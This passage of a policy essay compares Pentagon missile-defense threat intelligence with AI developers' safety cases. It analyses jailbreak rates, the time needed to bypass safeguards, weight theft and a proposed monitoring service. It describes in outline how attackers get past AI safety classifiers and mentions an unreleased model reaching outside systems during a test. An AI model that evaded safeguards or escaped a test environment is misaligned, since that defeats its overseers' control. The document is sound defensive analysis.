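### The repairs, and the same problem in a new program

The request lists were the easiest problem to fix. By October 2021, MDA and the intelligence organizations had set up quarterly meetings where MDA presented its ranked needs and the analysts presented their production plans. A May 2022 memorandum formalized the arrangement. In June 2023, intelligence officials told GAO that the meetings had significantly improved coordination. This is fairly good evidence because their organizations had complained about the old system.

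MDA and the intelligence organizations also agreed in May 2022 to develop threat models jointly. They turned a working group from 2019 into a permanent Joint Threat Modeling Program, with procedures to support outside validation. GAO counts its recommendation on validation as implemented because this process exists, but does not say in its follow-up how many models have since been validated.

MDA took longer to involve intelligence analysts in design decisions. In early 2020 it consulted them about the threats that its Next Generation Interceptor should defeat. The interceptor is planned to replace the missiles that protect the US homeland, and the Pentagon's cost office expects the program to cost more than $17 billion for an initial 20 interceptors and additional test articles. In January 2021 the under secretary responsible for acquisition told MDA to include the intelligence organizations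 in all the program's formal technical reviews. But DIA told GAO that it knew of nobody who had been invited to or had attended that year's system requirements reviews. In 2023 MDA revised the threats assigned to the interceptor without first sharing its recommendations with other organizations, although it had said it would share them.

The program did not use critical intelligence parameters either, because MDA's exemption covers them. Pentagon acquisition officials considered MDA's own monitoring equivalent, but GAO found that MDA had no comparable steps for reporting significant changes in the threat to senior officials outside the agency.

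The Department of Defense rejected four of the five recommendations in GAO's June 2024 report, including both of those about threats. It replied that MDA was in constant contact with the intelligence organizations and that the interceptor's threat requirements were robust. It added that any relevant threat outside the parametric threat space already had to be reported promptly to senior leaders. That reporting requirement depends on analysts knowing the threat space well enough to notice when an adversary has moved beyond it.

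In September 2024 the under secretary nevertheless ordered MDA to give the intelligence organizations indicators for monitoring threats to the interceptor's key performance requirements. These indicators serve roughly the same purpose as critical intelligence parameters. GAO reports that MDA submitted them in early fiscal 2025, more than four years after officials approved the interceptor's requirements. An official in the under secretary's office told GAO in July 2025 that the office would keep requiring collaboration "as appropriate", so the requirement still depends heavily on who is under secretary.

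In its fiscal 2025 review of the missile defense VOLT report, the threat resource group identified emerging threats so that the report would cover what the defenses were likely to face at different times. DOT&E says the report's author works in an intelligence production center, which suggests that MDA no longer compiles the report alone.

Threat models remain a bottleneck. According to DOT&E, independent testers in fiscal 2024 had accredited more than 90 percent of the models of US radars and other equipment used in ground tests, but not the newer threat models, which could still take several years to develop. The fiscal 2025 edition of DOT&E's *Missile Defense System (MDS)* repeats a warning the office has given since fiscal 2021 that adversaries develop threats faster than MDA develops the targets and models to represent them.

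MDA also stopped funding a digital simulation of the whole missile defense system in fiscal 2024. DOT&E considers such a tool necessary to fully assess the system's effectiveness, so if old threat information did weaken the defenses, the department would have trouble measuring how much. MDA's budget request for fiscal 2027 includes a new cloud-based simulation and roughly triples planned spending on modeling over five years, adding about $100 million a year.

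## What AI safety cases assume about attackers

The Missile Defense Agency built its own models of enemy missiles, partly because it thought nobody else could supply them in time. AI developers also write their own descriptions of attackers, often in the same document that argues their model is safe. One of the fullest public examples is the February 2026 Risk Report, in which Anthropic considered whether individuals or small groups could use its Claude models to make known biological or chemical weapons. It rated its models' contribution to catastrophic risk "very low but not negligible".

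The argument is effectively a safety case, though it isn't called one. Anthropic could not rule out that its best models would help such people significantly, so it relied on safeguards, mainly classifiers, which are AI filters that monitor conversations and block dangerous answers. Anthropic writes that the argument "rests on several key assumptions" and says it is uncertain about "threat actor characteristics and skill levels".

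An AI safety case's external assumptions cover what attackers can do without the model, how much effort it takes to defeat the safeguards, who could steal the model, and how much more the same model can do with better tools.

### What attackers can do without the model

Developers often measure danger as uplift, which is how much better people do with a model than without it. In a trial of Claude Opus 4, a model from May 2025, Anthropic gave participants two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Participants who could use the internet but not Anthropic's models scored 25 percent. Those with a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 4, scored 42 percent. Those who had the internet and Opus 4, with its safeguards removed, scored 63 percent, about 2.5 times the score without a model. Anthropic's threshold for stronger safeguards was 2.8 times, but it gave Opus 4 those safeguards anyway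 because it was no longer comfortable ruling out the need for them.

Suppose someone repeated the trial and gave the control group an open-weight model, one that anybody can download and run, that was as helpful as Sonnet 4. The control group would score 42 percent, and the uplift from Opus 4 would fall to 1.5 times (63 / 42) even though Opus 4 was as helpful as before. No model could reach the threshold of 2.8 times, because that would require a score of 118 percent. The same is true for any control score above 36 percent. Falling below the threshold would then be no evidence that a model needs only light safeguards, and the world would be more dangerous than when Anthropic set the threshold.

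Developers can avoid this by fixing the baseline at a past date, so that a model cannot look harmless just because competing models are dangerous. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its framework for managing catastrophic risk, defines the threshold for novel weapons by comparison with a world that has "only […] the best AI models as of 2023". OpenAI's similar framework, the *Preparedness Framework*, compares the help a model gives novices with the help they could get from tools available in 2021.

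But a real attacker has today's tools. In Anthropic's trial, every participant's plan contained critical failures. That is reassuring only if an attacker could not fix them with another model's help. So a developer needs the old baseline to judge its own model's contribution and a current one to judge whether an attack would succeed.

The current baseline is rising. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in late 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. That estimate covers general ability, and the gap in biology may be different. In a July 2026 statement on open-weight models, Anthropic pointed out that they are very difficult to guardrail or monitor and can't be withdrawn after release. Developers can also copy a closed model's abilities by training another model on its answers, which is called distillation. The copy may have some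 of the original's dangerous abilities without its safeguards. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) includes a case of illicit distillation involving the company's most capable class of models.

### How much effort it takes to defeat the safeguards

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Anthropic worries most about universal jailbreaks, which work on nearly any question in a dangerous field without making the answers much worse. Its February report makes two linked assumptions about them: a non-expert would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, and effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks will be available on at most one day in every five to ten. The second assumption is carried over from an earlier report.

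The second assumption supports a low risk estimate much more strongly if the first is true. An attacker who needs 60 days of help, and can get it on one day in five to ten, will take 300 to 600 days to collect it. If one day's conversation is enough, the average wait is five to ten days. Anthropic concedes that it cannot have "a confident view" on whether a short interaction would help. If it would, the safeguards still block many requests, but the case for a very low risk is much weaker.

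By February 2026, the evidence on public jailbreaks was better than Anthropic had predicted. Anthropic knew of no public jailbreaks since it introduced stronger classifiers in May 2025, even though it was paying up to $45,000 for each new universal jailbreak and more than 100 hackers were trying every month. But it had taken longer than it hoped to fix the jailbreaks that testers reported privately.

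Anthropic's next Risk Report, in August 2026, was less reassuring. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary on it, *Anthropic Risk Report*, the UK government's AI Security Institute was much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other sources. A bug bounty may therefore yield few jailbreaks because the hackers who entered it lacked the skill to find more. Changes in the strength of the safeguards are also hard to measure because developers and governments have not agreed on a severity scale for jailbreaks, as Anthropic noted when it proposed one.

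The classifiers also failed in a more basic way, regardless of attackers' skill. From May 2025 to April 2026 they did not run on any traffic through the platforms Anthropic uses to collect human feedback, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. About 50,000 people, vetted by outside vendors, had access. The February report, published during this period, listed two large exemptions from the classifiers and put the rest at "a few hundred total users". Like the Army with the untested armor on its Strykers, Anthropic had a false premise about its own system and could find the mistake by inspecting that system. According to Mowshowitz, the August report also raised the February risk rating from "very low" to "low".

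For one later model, Fable 5, Anthropic avoided relying on a precise estimate of attackers' effort. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that the model launched with almost all biology questions blocked. Such a broad block makes it harder for attackers to pass off dangerous work as ordinary research, but it also denies ordinary researchers the model's help.

### Who could steal the weights

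A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who has them can run the model without the developer's classifiers. If an attacker steals the weights, the safety case's conclusions about blocked answers no longer apply to that attacker.

Anthropic's February report claims that theft would be difficult for most attackers, "excluding sophisticated insiders and attackers with nation-state backing". Until May 2025, Anthropic's policy explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, but that month Anthropic widened the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic reasoned that the danger from known biological weapons came from large numbers of people getting access to an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak than through theft.

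That reasoning works for a lone novice, but not for a government weapons program, which may need only one copy. When Anthropic explained Fable 5's safeguards, it cited the US intelligence community's 2026 assessment that several states probably have active biological and chemical weapons programs. It wrote that frontier models could accelerate these programs. Anthropic's security claim therefore leaves out these states, among others, even though their weapons programs helped to justify stricter filters.

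Anthropic can defend this as long as its models would not help such a program much. The February report judged this to be true of Claude Opus 4.6, and rated the risk from novel weapons as low "but with substantial uncertainty". For later models that cross the threshold for novel weapons, Anthropic recommends that the industry adopt security roughly matching RAND's fourth level, which is meant to stop most operations by the best state hackers. Anthropic does not promise to meet that recommendation regardless of what its competitors do.

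The premise about ordinary attackers is changing too, because AI can help them break into computers. Anthropic has no separate threat model for offensive cyber operations, but *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's post, says cyber was the main reason for changes in the August report, including in its appendix on weight security. Anthropic later wrote in the system card (the report on a model's tests) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 that they had the strongest cyber abilities of any models it had released. A small group with tools like these may be able to attempt attacks that once took a large team, so a security test against "most attackers" has to specify which tools the attackers had. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's August report kept the same security standard, which still leaves states out of scope.

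### How much better tools improve the same model

A finding that a model cannot do something dangerous depends on how hard the testers tried to make it succeed. After release, users can connect the model to specialist software, write better prompts or let it make many attempts. These changes can make the model more useful to an attacker even though its weights stay the same.

Repeated attempts can make a large difference. If a model completes a task 30 percent of the time, at least one of five independent attempts will succeed 83 percent of the time (1 − 0.7⁵). The attacker still has to recognize the successful attempt, which is easier with a computer program that runs than with a laboratory protocol. If a developer tested one attempt and concluded that the model was too unreliable to be dangerous, that conclusion would no longer hold once attackers had an easy way to check the results.

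Developers do underestimate their models in this way. In an October 2024 review, Anthropic (2026) admitted that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as generating several answers and keeping the best, but it thought the risk of a substantial underestimate was low. At the same time, it dropped a requirement to leave a safety margin equivalent to a sixfold scale-up of the model, because it did not know how to predict such a margin with confidence. Weapon designers who look ten years ahead have the same difficulty, but the Pentagon's rule still requires them to write down a forecast.

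Anthropic did use a short forecast for a different risk in its February 2026 report. It asked 16 technical staff whether better tools could, within three months, turn Claude Opus 4.6 into a replacement for a junior researcher. None thought it met that threshold. Asking a similar question about attackers would at least tie the safety case's premise about them to a specific date.

The problem persisted with Mythos 5.1. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, examined a biological design test in which Anthropic compared the model with people, and estimated that the people had two to ten times the model's resources. It also criticized Anthropic for having developed no new automated tests for novel chemical and biological weapons since at least late May 2026. Both criticisms weaken the evidence that the model was safe, though neither shows that it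 was dangerous.

### How a good trial goes out of date

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) describes the best public test of what novices can do with AI in a real laboratory. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to work on five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from its known genetic sequence.

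The researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet without AI, and 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without safety classifiers. Everyone received four hours of training in using AI before being assigned to a group, and the staff who judged the results did not know which group had produced a sample.

Only four participants with AI (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five without it (6.6 percent), a difference that was not statistically significant. In growing cells, the easiest core task, 68.8 percent of participants with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of those without it, and the group with AI succeeded about six days sooner. AI users were also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. When the researchers pooled the tasks in a statistical model after the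 trial, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 percent credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

That is weaker evidence of safety than the headline result suggests. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. Because so few people in either group finished, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It does show fairly well that AI models' excellent scores on biology tests had not given novices a large advantage in the lab. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

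The trial's results are still accurate, but they describe attackers using the AI of summer 2025. GPT-5 arrived about two weeks before the trial ended, and no newer major model was in the trial for more than a few days. The paper appeared in February 2026, almost six months after the last session. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic cited the 1.42 figure in its August 2026 Risk Report, which covered models at least a year newer than those in the trial.

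Some parts of the trial are more out of date than others. New jailbreaks and model theft don't affect the result, because the researchers had already switched off the classifiers. Better tools matter more. Participants struggled with one of the core tasks because the models often gave them incorrect genetic sequences and materials, and Hong and colleagues note that newer specialist systems make significantly fewer errors in sequence analysis. Users have also had more practice with AI since the trial. The researchers caution against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case, or of what AI could do with added tools.

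The trial can still support a claim about novices using mid-2025 chatbots, and it is a good reason to distrust a safety case (or an alarming forecast) that rests on written tests alone. It cannot support the claim that a model from late 2026 gives novices little help. Using the upper limit of 2.62 as a margin does not fix this, because that limit covers statistical uncertainty about the old models, not progress since then. The trial may be most useful in the long run as a baseline. If researchers repeated the same tasks with current models and kept the AI-free group, they could measure how much the help novices get from AI had changed. A third group using open-weight models would show what attackers can now do without the developer's help.

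### What makes a developer look again

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have published frameworks for severe risks. The frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all include some way to revisit a safety argument.

Anthropic's schedule is the most frequent. Under the July 2026 version of its policy, it publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. It must also publish a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analyzed, or within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds. The policy sets no such deadline for reporting a change in the world. A report can describe the situation as it was 30 days before publication, so an event just after that date might not have to appear in a report for about seven months.

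OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires a review at least once a year. OpenAI also has an overlapping *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to cover its legal duties. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, this framework also has a yearly review, and OpenAI must make updates if a model's capabilities change materially or if new integrations raise the risk. The integrations trigger is useful because it covers some of the tools that make an unchanged model more capable, at least when OpenAI knows about them.

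Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) centers on critical capability levels, at which a model could pose severe risks without further safeguards. The company aims to detect when a model reaches these levels, throughout the model's life. Version 3.0, from September 2025, called for an update at least once a year, and sooner if the company had reasonable grounds to think the framework was no longer adequate. Google DeepMind has published a new version every seven to nine months. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes the April 2026 changes but finds that the framework still relies on internal judgment, with limited outside accountability.

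| Developer | Regular review | Triggers in the model or its deployment | Triggers in the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Risk Report every three to six months | A significantly more capable public model, or a significantly riskier internal one | None with a deadline for attackers, though some commitments depend on competitors' safety measures |
| OpenAI | At least once a year | A material change in capabilities, or a riskier integration | A competitor's release of a dangerous model without comparable safeguards |
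| Google DeepMind | At least once a year (version 3.0) | A model's approach to a critical capability level | Reasonable grounds to doubt that the framework is adequate (version 3.0) |

OpenAI's trigger in the last column allows it to relax its own requirements under the Preparedness Framework if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first judge that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it must announce the change and remain more protective than the competitor. The rule makes sense for limiting the risk that one developer adds, since its safeguards prevent less harm when attackers can use another model. Under US weapons policy, however, a greater threat is a reason to consider stronger protection.

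Incidents also lead developers to reassess their risks and safeguards. OpenAI began preparing another version of its Preparedness Framework after an unreleased model reached outside systems during a test, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models after similar disclosures. Both companies were responding to their models' behavior rather than to new information about attackers.

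Anthropic monitors outside developments between reports. In February 2026 it listed the changes it watches for, including the number of potential attackers and how long they would need a model's help. It pays vendors to search criminal markets for jailbreaks, and it would be concerned if jailbreaks were worth more there than its bounty pays. The bounty's $45,000 maximum is therefore close to a critical intelligence parameter, because outsiders' behavior can push the value of a jailbreak past it. But the report sets no deadline for reopening the safety case if that happens. Anthropic also publishes cases of real misuse, but only those it has noticed, mostly on its own services, so an attacker who runs an open-weight model at home will not appear in its logs.

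### Safety cases that update themselves

*Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (Cârlan et al., 2024) proposed a way to tie reviews to the premises themselves. It adapted methods from self-driving cars, whose makers must keep a safety argument current as their software and the roads change. The developer writes the safety case in a form that a computer can check, linking each claim to its evidence, and attaches safety performance indicators to the claims. An indicator is a measurement with a limit, and a claim loses its support when the measurement passes that limit.

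This method could be applied to Anthropic's assumption about public jailbreaks. Suppose the safety case assumes that an effective jailbreak is available on no more than one day in five, and monitoring finds that one was available on 20 of the last 60 days. The software would flag that assumption and every conclusion that depends on it, up to the overall risk rating. People would then have to decide whether to add safeguards, restrict the model or defend a higher rating. Cârlan and colleagues call the process semi-automated because people make these decisions, and they stress that updating a safety case cannot fix one that was wrong from the start. They demonstrated the method on a template for a safety case about cyberattacks, not on a deployed model.

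*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to attackers' effort. In its hypothetical case, a developer pays testers to break the safeguards, estimates how much work this takes, and uses the estimate to model how many attackers would give up and how much harm the rest could do. Because the testing continues after release, the developer can update its estimate of the risk and respond when jailbreaks become easier to find. The result still depends on the developer's guesses about how many attackers there are and how persistent they would be, which the testing cannot measure.

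Some premises are much easier to measure than others. A developer can rerun its capability tests every month with the latest tools, and it can time how long testers need to find a jailbreak. It has no comparable way to measure a foreign intelligence service's ability to steal weights, and a successful theft might leave no trace. To track what attackers can do without its model, the developer would have to test other companies' models regularly, including open-weight ones. If it chose only the indicators that were easy to measure, it would update its safety case constantly and still miss the most important changes.

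## What a threat baseline service for AI deployments would contain

AI developers that want to keep their safety cases current must find out for themselves what attackers can do. The Pentagon divides this work among several organizations. A similar service for AI would need seven parts: a shared library of threat modules, a short report for each deployment, critical parameters, outside validation, forecasts and notices, a decision-maker who must act on them, and a record of the decisions. This design is an inference from weapons practice. Nobody runs such a service, and the closest published proposals each cover only part of it.

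The need for upkeep is fairly well recognized. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticizes the literature on AI safety cases for neglecting what happens to a case after a system's release. By contrast, it notes, owners of military systems keep reassessing them until retirement. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, has published a mathematical proof in support of securing AI systems through continuous monitoring and updates. But a developer that accepts this still needs someone to supply the updates.

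A hypothetical deployment shows how the parts would fit together. A company sells access to an AI assistant that could help a novice make a biological weapon if its safeguards failed. The safety case assumes that an attacker needs more time to defeat the safeguards than the 12 hours the company needs to detect the attempt and block the account. The company controls its own response time, but the attacker's time, now 40 hours, depends partly on the safeguards and partly on methods that attackers are still inventing.

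### A shared library of threat modules

The first part would be a threat library modeled on DIA's. AI developers have many threats in common, as weapon programs do, so they could share modules on jailbreaks, open-weight models, tools that make a model more capable, theft of weights, and ways around account bans. Developers would contribute the misuse they see on their own services and the jailbreaks that testers report to them, while governments would add test results and intelligence. Each module would give a dated estimate, a forecast, and the analysts' reasoning for both.

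A module also has to specify the attacker. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) proposes six attributes for this: technical sophistication, knowledge of the field, organization, infrastructure, money and time. The paper, written for a master's degree at Tsinghua University, divides them into 29 tiers and bases the financial tiers on what past attacks cost. Nearly all of 40 terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013 cost less than $50,000. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo spent about $69 million, in 2026 dollars, on its program to make the nerve agent sarin.

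Two attackers of similar overall ability can need very different help from a model. One of Zhang's examples is a lone extremist with graduate training in microbiology and access to a university laboratory, who already has most of the knowledge needed and would mainly use a model for planning. Another is a five-person criminal gang that has money and hacking tools but knows little about its target. A single module covering all moderately capable attackers would therefore fit neither.

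The nearest thing to a public library is ATLAS, a knowledge base of attacks on AI systems and countermeasures to them. MITRE, a US nonprofit research organization, maintains it. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that ATLAS has moved to monthly releases. That is much more frequent than the Pentagon's two-year refresh. The latest phase of work on ATLAS added more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques, over 20 case studies, and a filter that separates emerging threats from mature ones. It also produced a first "rapid response" report, a format for analyzing new incidents quickly. But the invented company can't learn from a catalog of techniques whether an attacker needs 40 hours or four, or how that figure is likely to change.

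More sensitive material passes through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Its members (Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) signed a voluntary sharing agreement in March 2025. According to the Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, they have since exchanged security vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks. The agreement also covers information about potential attackers, and members may use what they receive to profile them. So the six companies already share much of the information that modules would need. The Forum plans to extend the agreement to other developers and is exploring how to share with governments.

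AI modules would need short expiry dates. An earlier Department of the Air Force instruction generally required threat information to be less than five years old, but even five months may be too long for some AI threats. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that recent open-weight models were about as good at cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. A developer relying on a module from 2025 would therefore have overestimated how long it would take attackers to get an open-weight model as good at hacking as its own.

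### A short report for each deployment

The second part is modeled on the VOLT report, which explains why each module is relevant to a particular weapon. The developer's engineers and the service's analysts would go through the safety case together, list every external premise, and attach the relevant modules to each one.

For the invented assistant, the estimate of 40 hours would come from the module on jailbreaks. The module on open-weight models would also belong in the report, because an attacker who can get the same help from one of those models has no need to defeat the assistant's safeguards. The module on account bans would belong there too. If the company blocks someone after 12 hours and that person carries on under a new name, four accounts are enough for 40 hours of work. The safety case therefore assumes that attackers can't easily open new accounts or take their progress with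 them, even if nobody has written that down. In the example safety case by Clymer and colleagues, a separate team of testers looks for ways around account bans, and the developer increases its main estimate by the time an attacker loses to bans.

The finished report might be only a few pages long. It would give the current value of each premise, how far that value is from the point where the claim fails, and how long the claim should remain valid.

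Information like this can be hard to find in a real safety case. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model lacked the ability to cause severe harm by covertly pursuing goals its developer did not intend. The reviewers could not tell whether the argument covered only the model or also its tools, memory and guardrails, or which of Google's roughly 185,000 employees would use the model. They recommend that developers state and justify how long a safety case is valid, and explain what observations would invalidate it. Although that safety case was about the model's own behavior, an analyst of outside threats would have the same problem, because nobody can work out whether a new attack tool breaks a claim without knowing which system the claim covers.

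### Critical parameters and their owners

For each premise, engineers would calculate the value at which the claim fails, as Air Force analysts do when they set a critical intelligence parameter. An organization other than the developer would then be responsible for measuring the parameter regularly and reporting the result.

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a paper on the safety of robots, lists what anyone monitoring an assumption should specify. The list works equally well here. For the invented assistant, the entries might be:

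- Assumption: defeating the biology safeguards takes longer than 12 hours.
- Signal: the time that outside testers need to find a universal jailbreak, measured every month.
- Threshold: 12 hours.
- Response and deadline: better safeguards or restricted access, in place before the breach.
- Authority: a named executive at the company.

The signal needs a careful definition. Davies, in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about AISI's work, reports that the institute's team needed about five hours to break one model's safeguards on a narrow set of biological requests, but only about ten minutes on other harmful requests. Some companies' latest models took around 30 minutes to break, and others around five hours. An average across subjects or companies would be almost useless to the invented company. Davies calls attack time "a pretty rough metric", and it also measures how long experts take. A developer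 can treat it as a cautious estimate for novices if the novices don't have better tools than the experts did.

The threshold needs the same care, because 40 hours of work is not much of a deterrent in itself. Clymer and colleagues treat the time spent evading safeguards as an addition to the time an attack would take anyway. Suppose an attacker needs r answers from the model, could get Q answers a day if it had no safeguards, and spends a total of E(r) days getting past them. Then

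p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

where p_pre and p_post are the chances of success without and with the safeguards. In other words, the attacker has the same chance of success as before, but reaches it E(r) days later. If an attack takes 60 eight-hour days without safeguards, 40 hours of evasion lengthens it to 65 days. Someone willing to spend 60 days on a weapon would probably spend 65. The 40 hours protects the public mainly because the company can block the account first, and the company loses that advantage once the figure falls below 12.

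### Validation by someone other than the developer

DIA validates threat assessments, and the threat resource group it runs with DOT&E oversees checks on the simulators and models that stand in for enemy weapons. In AI tests, the people trying to break the safeguards stand in for real attackers. A validator would likewise examine the testers' skills, tools, budget and time, and the data behind each module. It would then either approve the work for a stated use until a stated date or explain what was wrong with it.

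The validator could also compare old forecasts with what happened, which the Pentagon's checks on VOLT reports don't do. It may take a decade to find out whether analysts were right about a foreign radar, but the validator could score a six-month forecast about jailbreaks after six months. After a year or two, developers would know how much margin to allow for the service's errors.

Validation takes skilled people. Six people spent about a day a week for three months reviewing Google DeepMind's safety case, or roughly four person-months. A review of that size every quarter for each of ten deployments would need about 13 full-time staff (4 × 4 × 10 / 12). A shared library would reduce the work, because the validator would check each module only once.

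Zhang proposes that an independent body audit a developer's safety policy whenever the developer changes its attacker profiles, and audit its evaluations whenever it releases a frontier model. Zhang considers regular renewals unnecessary because these events would prompt audits often enough. But the developer causes both events, so if attackers become twice as fast during a quarter in which it publishes nothing, nobody has to review the safety case again. A validator that follows the defense model would also need to act when a module changes.

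The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a body that would provide accreditation, funding and independence for AI evaluations. It argues that AI safety claims still rely entirely on evaluations that companies run themselves or buy from vendors they choose. This understates the role of the US and British governments, which also test models, but neither government is responsible for approving a developer's description of its attackers.

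### Forecasts and notices of a breach

This part copies the Air Force's breach forecasts. For the invented assistant, suppose that analysts expect the time needed to defeat the safeguards to halve every five months. After t months it will be

B(t) = 40 × 2^(−t/5) hours.

It reaches 12 hours when t = 5 × log₂(40/12), or about 8.7 months. If new safeguards take three months to build and test, the company has to start by month 5.7, so it needs the warning by then. Attackers will still need about 18 hours at that point, 50% more than the 12 hours the company needs to block them.

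The 5.7 months also includes no time to check or debate the forecast. If validation takes two weeks and the company's decision takes another two, analysts have to send the notice by about month 4.7. Testers who measured quarterly would find a bypass time of about 26 hours at month 3 and 17 hours at month 6. The second result would come too late, so analysts would have to send the notice after the first, when the safeguards still seemed strong.

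The rate of decline would be uncertain too. If the bypass time halves every three months, the breach comes after 5.2 months and the warning is due by month 2.2. If it halves every eight months, the warning is due by month 10.9. As with the invented aircraft, a notice should therefore include the earliest plausible date of the breach. AISI's work on a related trend supports this. AISI found that the length of cyber tasks AI models can complete on their own has been doubling every few months, that the doubling has sped up, and that recent models exceeded its earlier trends. A forecast based on the older figures would have underestimated the pace of progress.

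Real bypass times can also rise. AISI's Frontier AI Trends Report describes a 40-fold increase in the expert time needed to find biological misuse jailbreaks between two models released six months apart. According to Davies, the first took about ten minutes to break and the second more than seven hours. Davies attributes the improvement mainly to companies' targeted investment in safeguards, since smarter models were only slightly harder to break. At the invented rate, attackers would need about 27 months to wear down a 40-fold increase (5 × log₂ 40). The service should report such improvements too, so developers can move their effort to weaker premises. But AISI has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested, and Davies expects attackers to keep developing more sophisticated methods.

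Bypass times may also not follow a smooth curve. AISI's team broke the first of those two models so quickly because it used an attack that was already public. If someone published a working jailbreak for the invented assistant, the bypass time could fall from 40 hours to a few minutes overnight, and a notice based on the trend would be useless. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique for generating universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. One discovery like that could undermine several developers' safety cases at once. The service would have to send notices of such events immediately, and developers would need a response they could carry out within hours, such as blocking most biology questions.

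The proposal by Clymer and colleagues is the closest published match for this part of the service. Their hypothetical developer uses continuing tests to forecast the risk one month ahead. If the forecast exceeds the limit, the developer has a month to improve the safeguards or restrict access. In their simulation, that is soon enough because novices need time to complete an attack, and the risk takes three months to pass the limit after a universal jailbreak appears.

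A one-month forecast would not warn the invented company soon enough to keep its assistant fully available. The warning would come at month 7.7, and the new safeguards would be ready two months after the breach. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that their one-month figure is arbitrary, and that it would be too long if a jailbreak let someone cause large-scale harm within days. The warning period has to be based on how long each developer needs to respond, just as a weapon's depends on how long a retrofit takes.

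### A decision-maker who must reopen the claim

Weapons rules set no deadline for the Configuration Steering Board to meet after a breach, but an AI service could set one. The named executive might have two weeks from a forecast or notice to reopen the claim and choose a response.

The executive at the invented company could add safeguards that make the assistant harder to break, or speed up monitoring. Detecting and blocking accounts in six hours instead of 12 would postpone the breach by another five months. The executive could also restrict biology questions to users whose identity the company has checked, or accept the risk and withdraw the claim that the safeguards hold. If the executive had not chosen an option by the date of the breach, the company would have to restrict biology questions until someone chose. The Pentagon has no such default for weapons, but without one, a company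 could keep relying on a false claim by postponing the decision.

Members of the Frontier Model Forum have no comparable duty under their agreement. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) separates continuous, voluntary information sharing by companies from reporting serious incidents to an authority and from responding to incidents as they happen. A forecast breach doesn't fit neatly into any of these three activities. Nothing has gone wrong yet, so there is no incident to report, and the Forum recommends voluntary channels for such early warnings. But a company can ignore a voluntary warning, and its safety case will still become false.

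The Forum has a reasonable objection to making the duty stricter: companies will share less information if sharing it can trigger legal obligations. The service could reduce this problem by applying the duty to every developer whose premise has failed, so that the company that reported the jailbreak would be no worse off than its competitors. A company that found a flaw only in its own model would still have some reason not to report it.

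### A record of what was decided

The executive would file a short record containing the notice, the options considered, the choice, the reasons for it, and the date of the next review. The validator would see the full record, and the public would see a version without details that could help an attacker.

Weapons practice is only a partial model for this, because outsiders often can't tell an accepted risk from an overlooked one. For AI, Zhang proposes a public registry where developers would file their attacker profiles before they know their evaluation results. Economists register their trial plans in a similar way, which makes it harder to change the question to fit the results. The registry could also hold critical parameters. If the invented company decided in month 8 that a bypass time of eight hours was acceptable, anyone could see that it had lowered the threshold just before the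 breach.

### What existing bodies supply

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which is part of NIST and tests AI models for the government, recently became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). CAISSI, AISI, the Frontier Model Forum and ATLAS together supply much of what the library would need but very little of what the rest of the service would need.

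| Body | What it could contribute | Recent output | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI | Tests of models' dangerous abilities | Evaluations of the open-weight models DeepSeek V4 Pro and, with AISI, Kimi K3; the DualChem chemistry test | Regular publication; forecasts for individual deployments |
| AISI | Tests of abilities and safeguards; trends over time | Gap between open-weight and closed models; growth in cyber abilities | Reports on individual deployments; notices timed to a developer's response |
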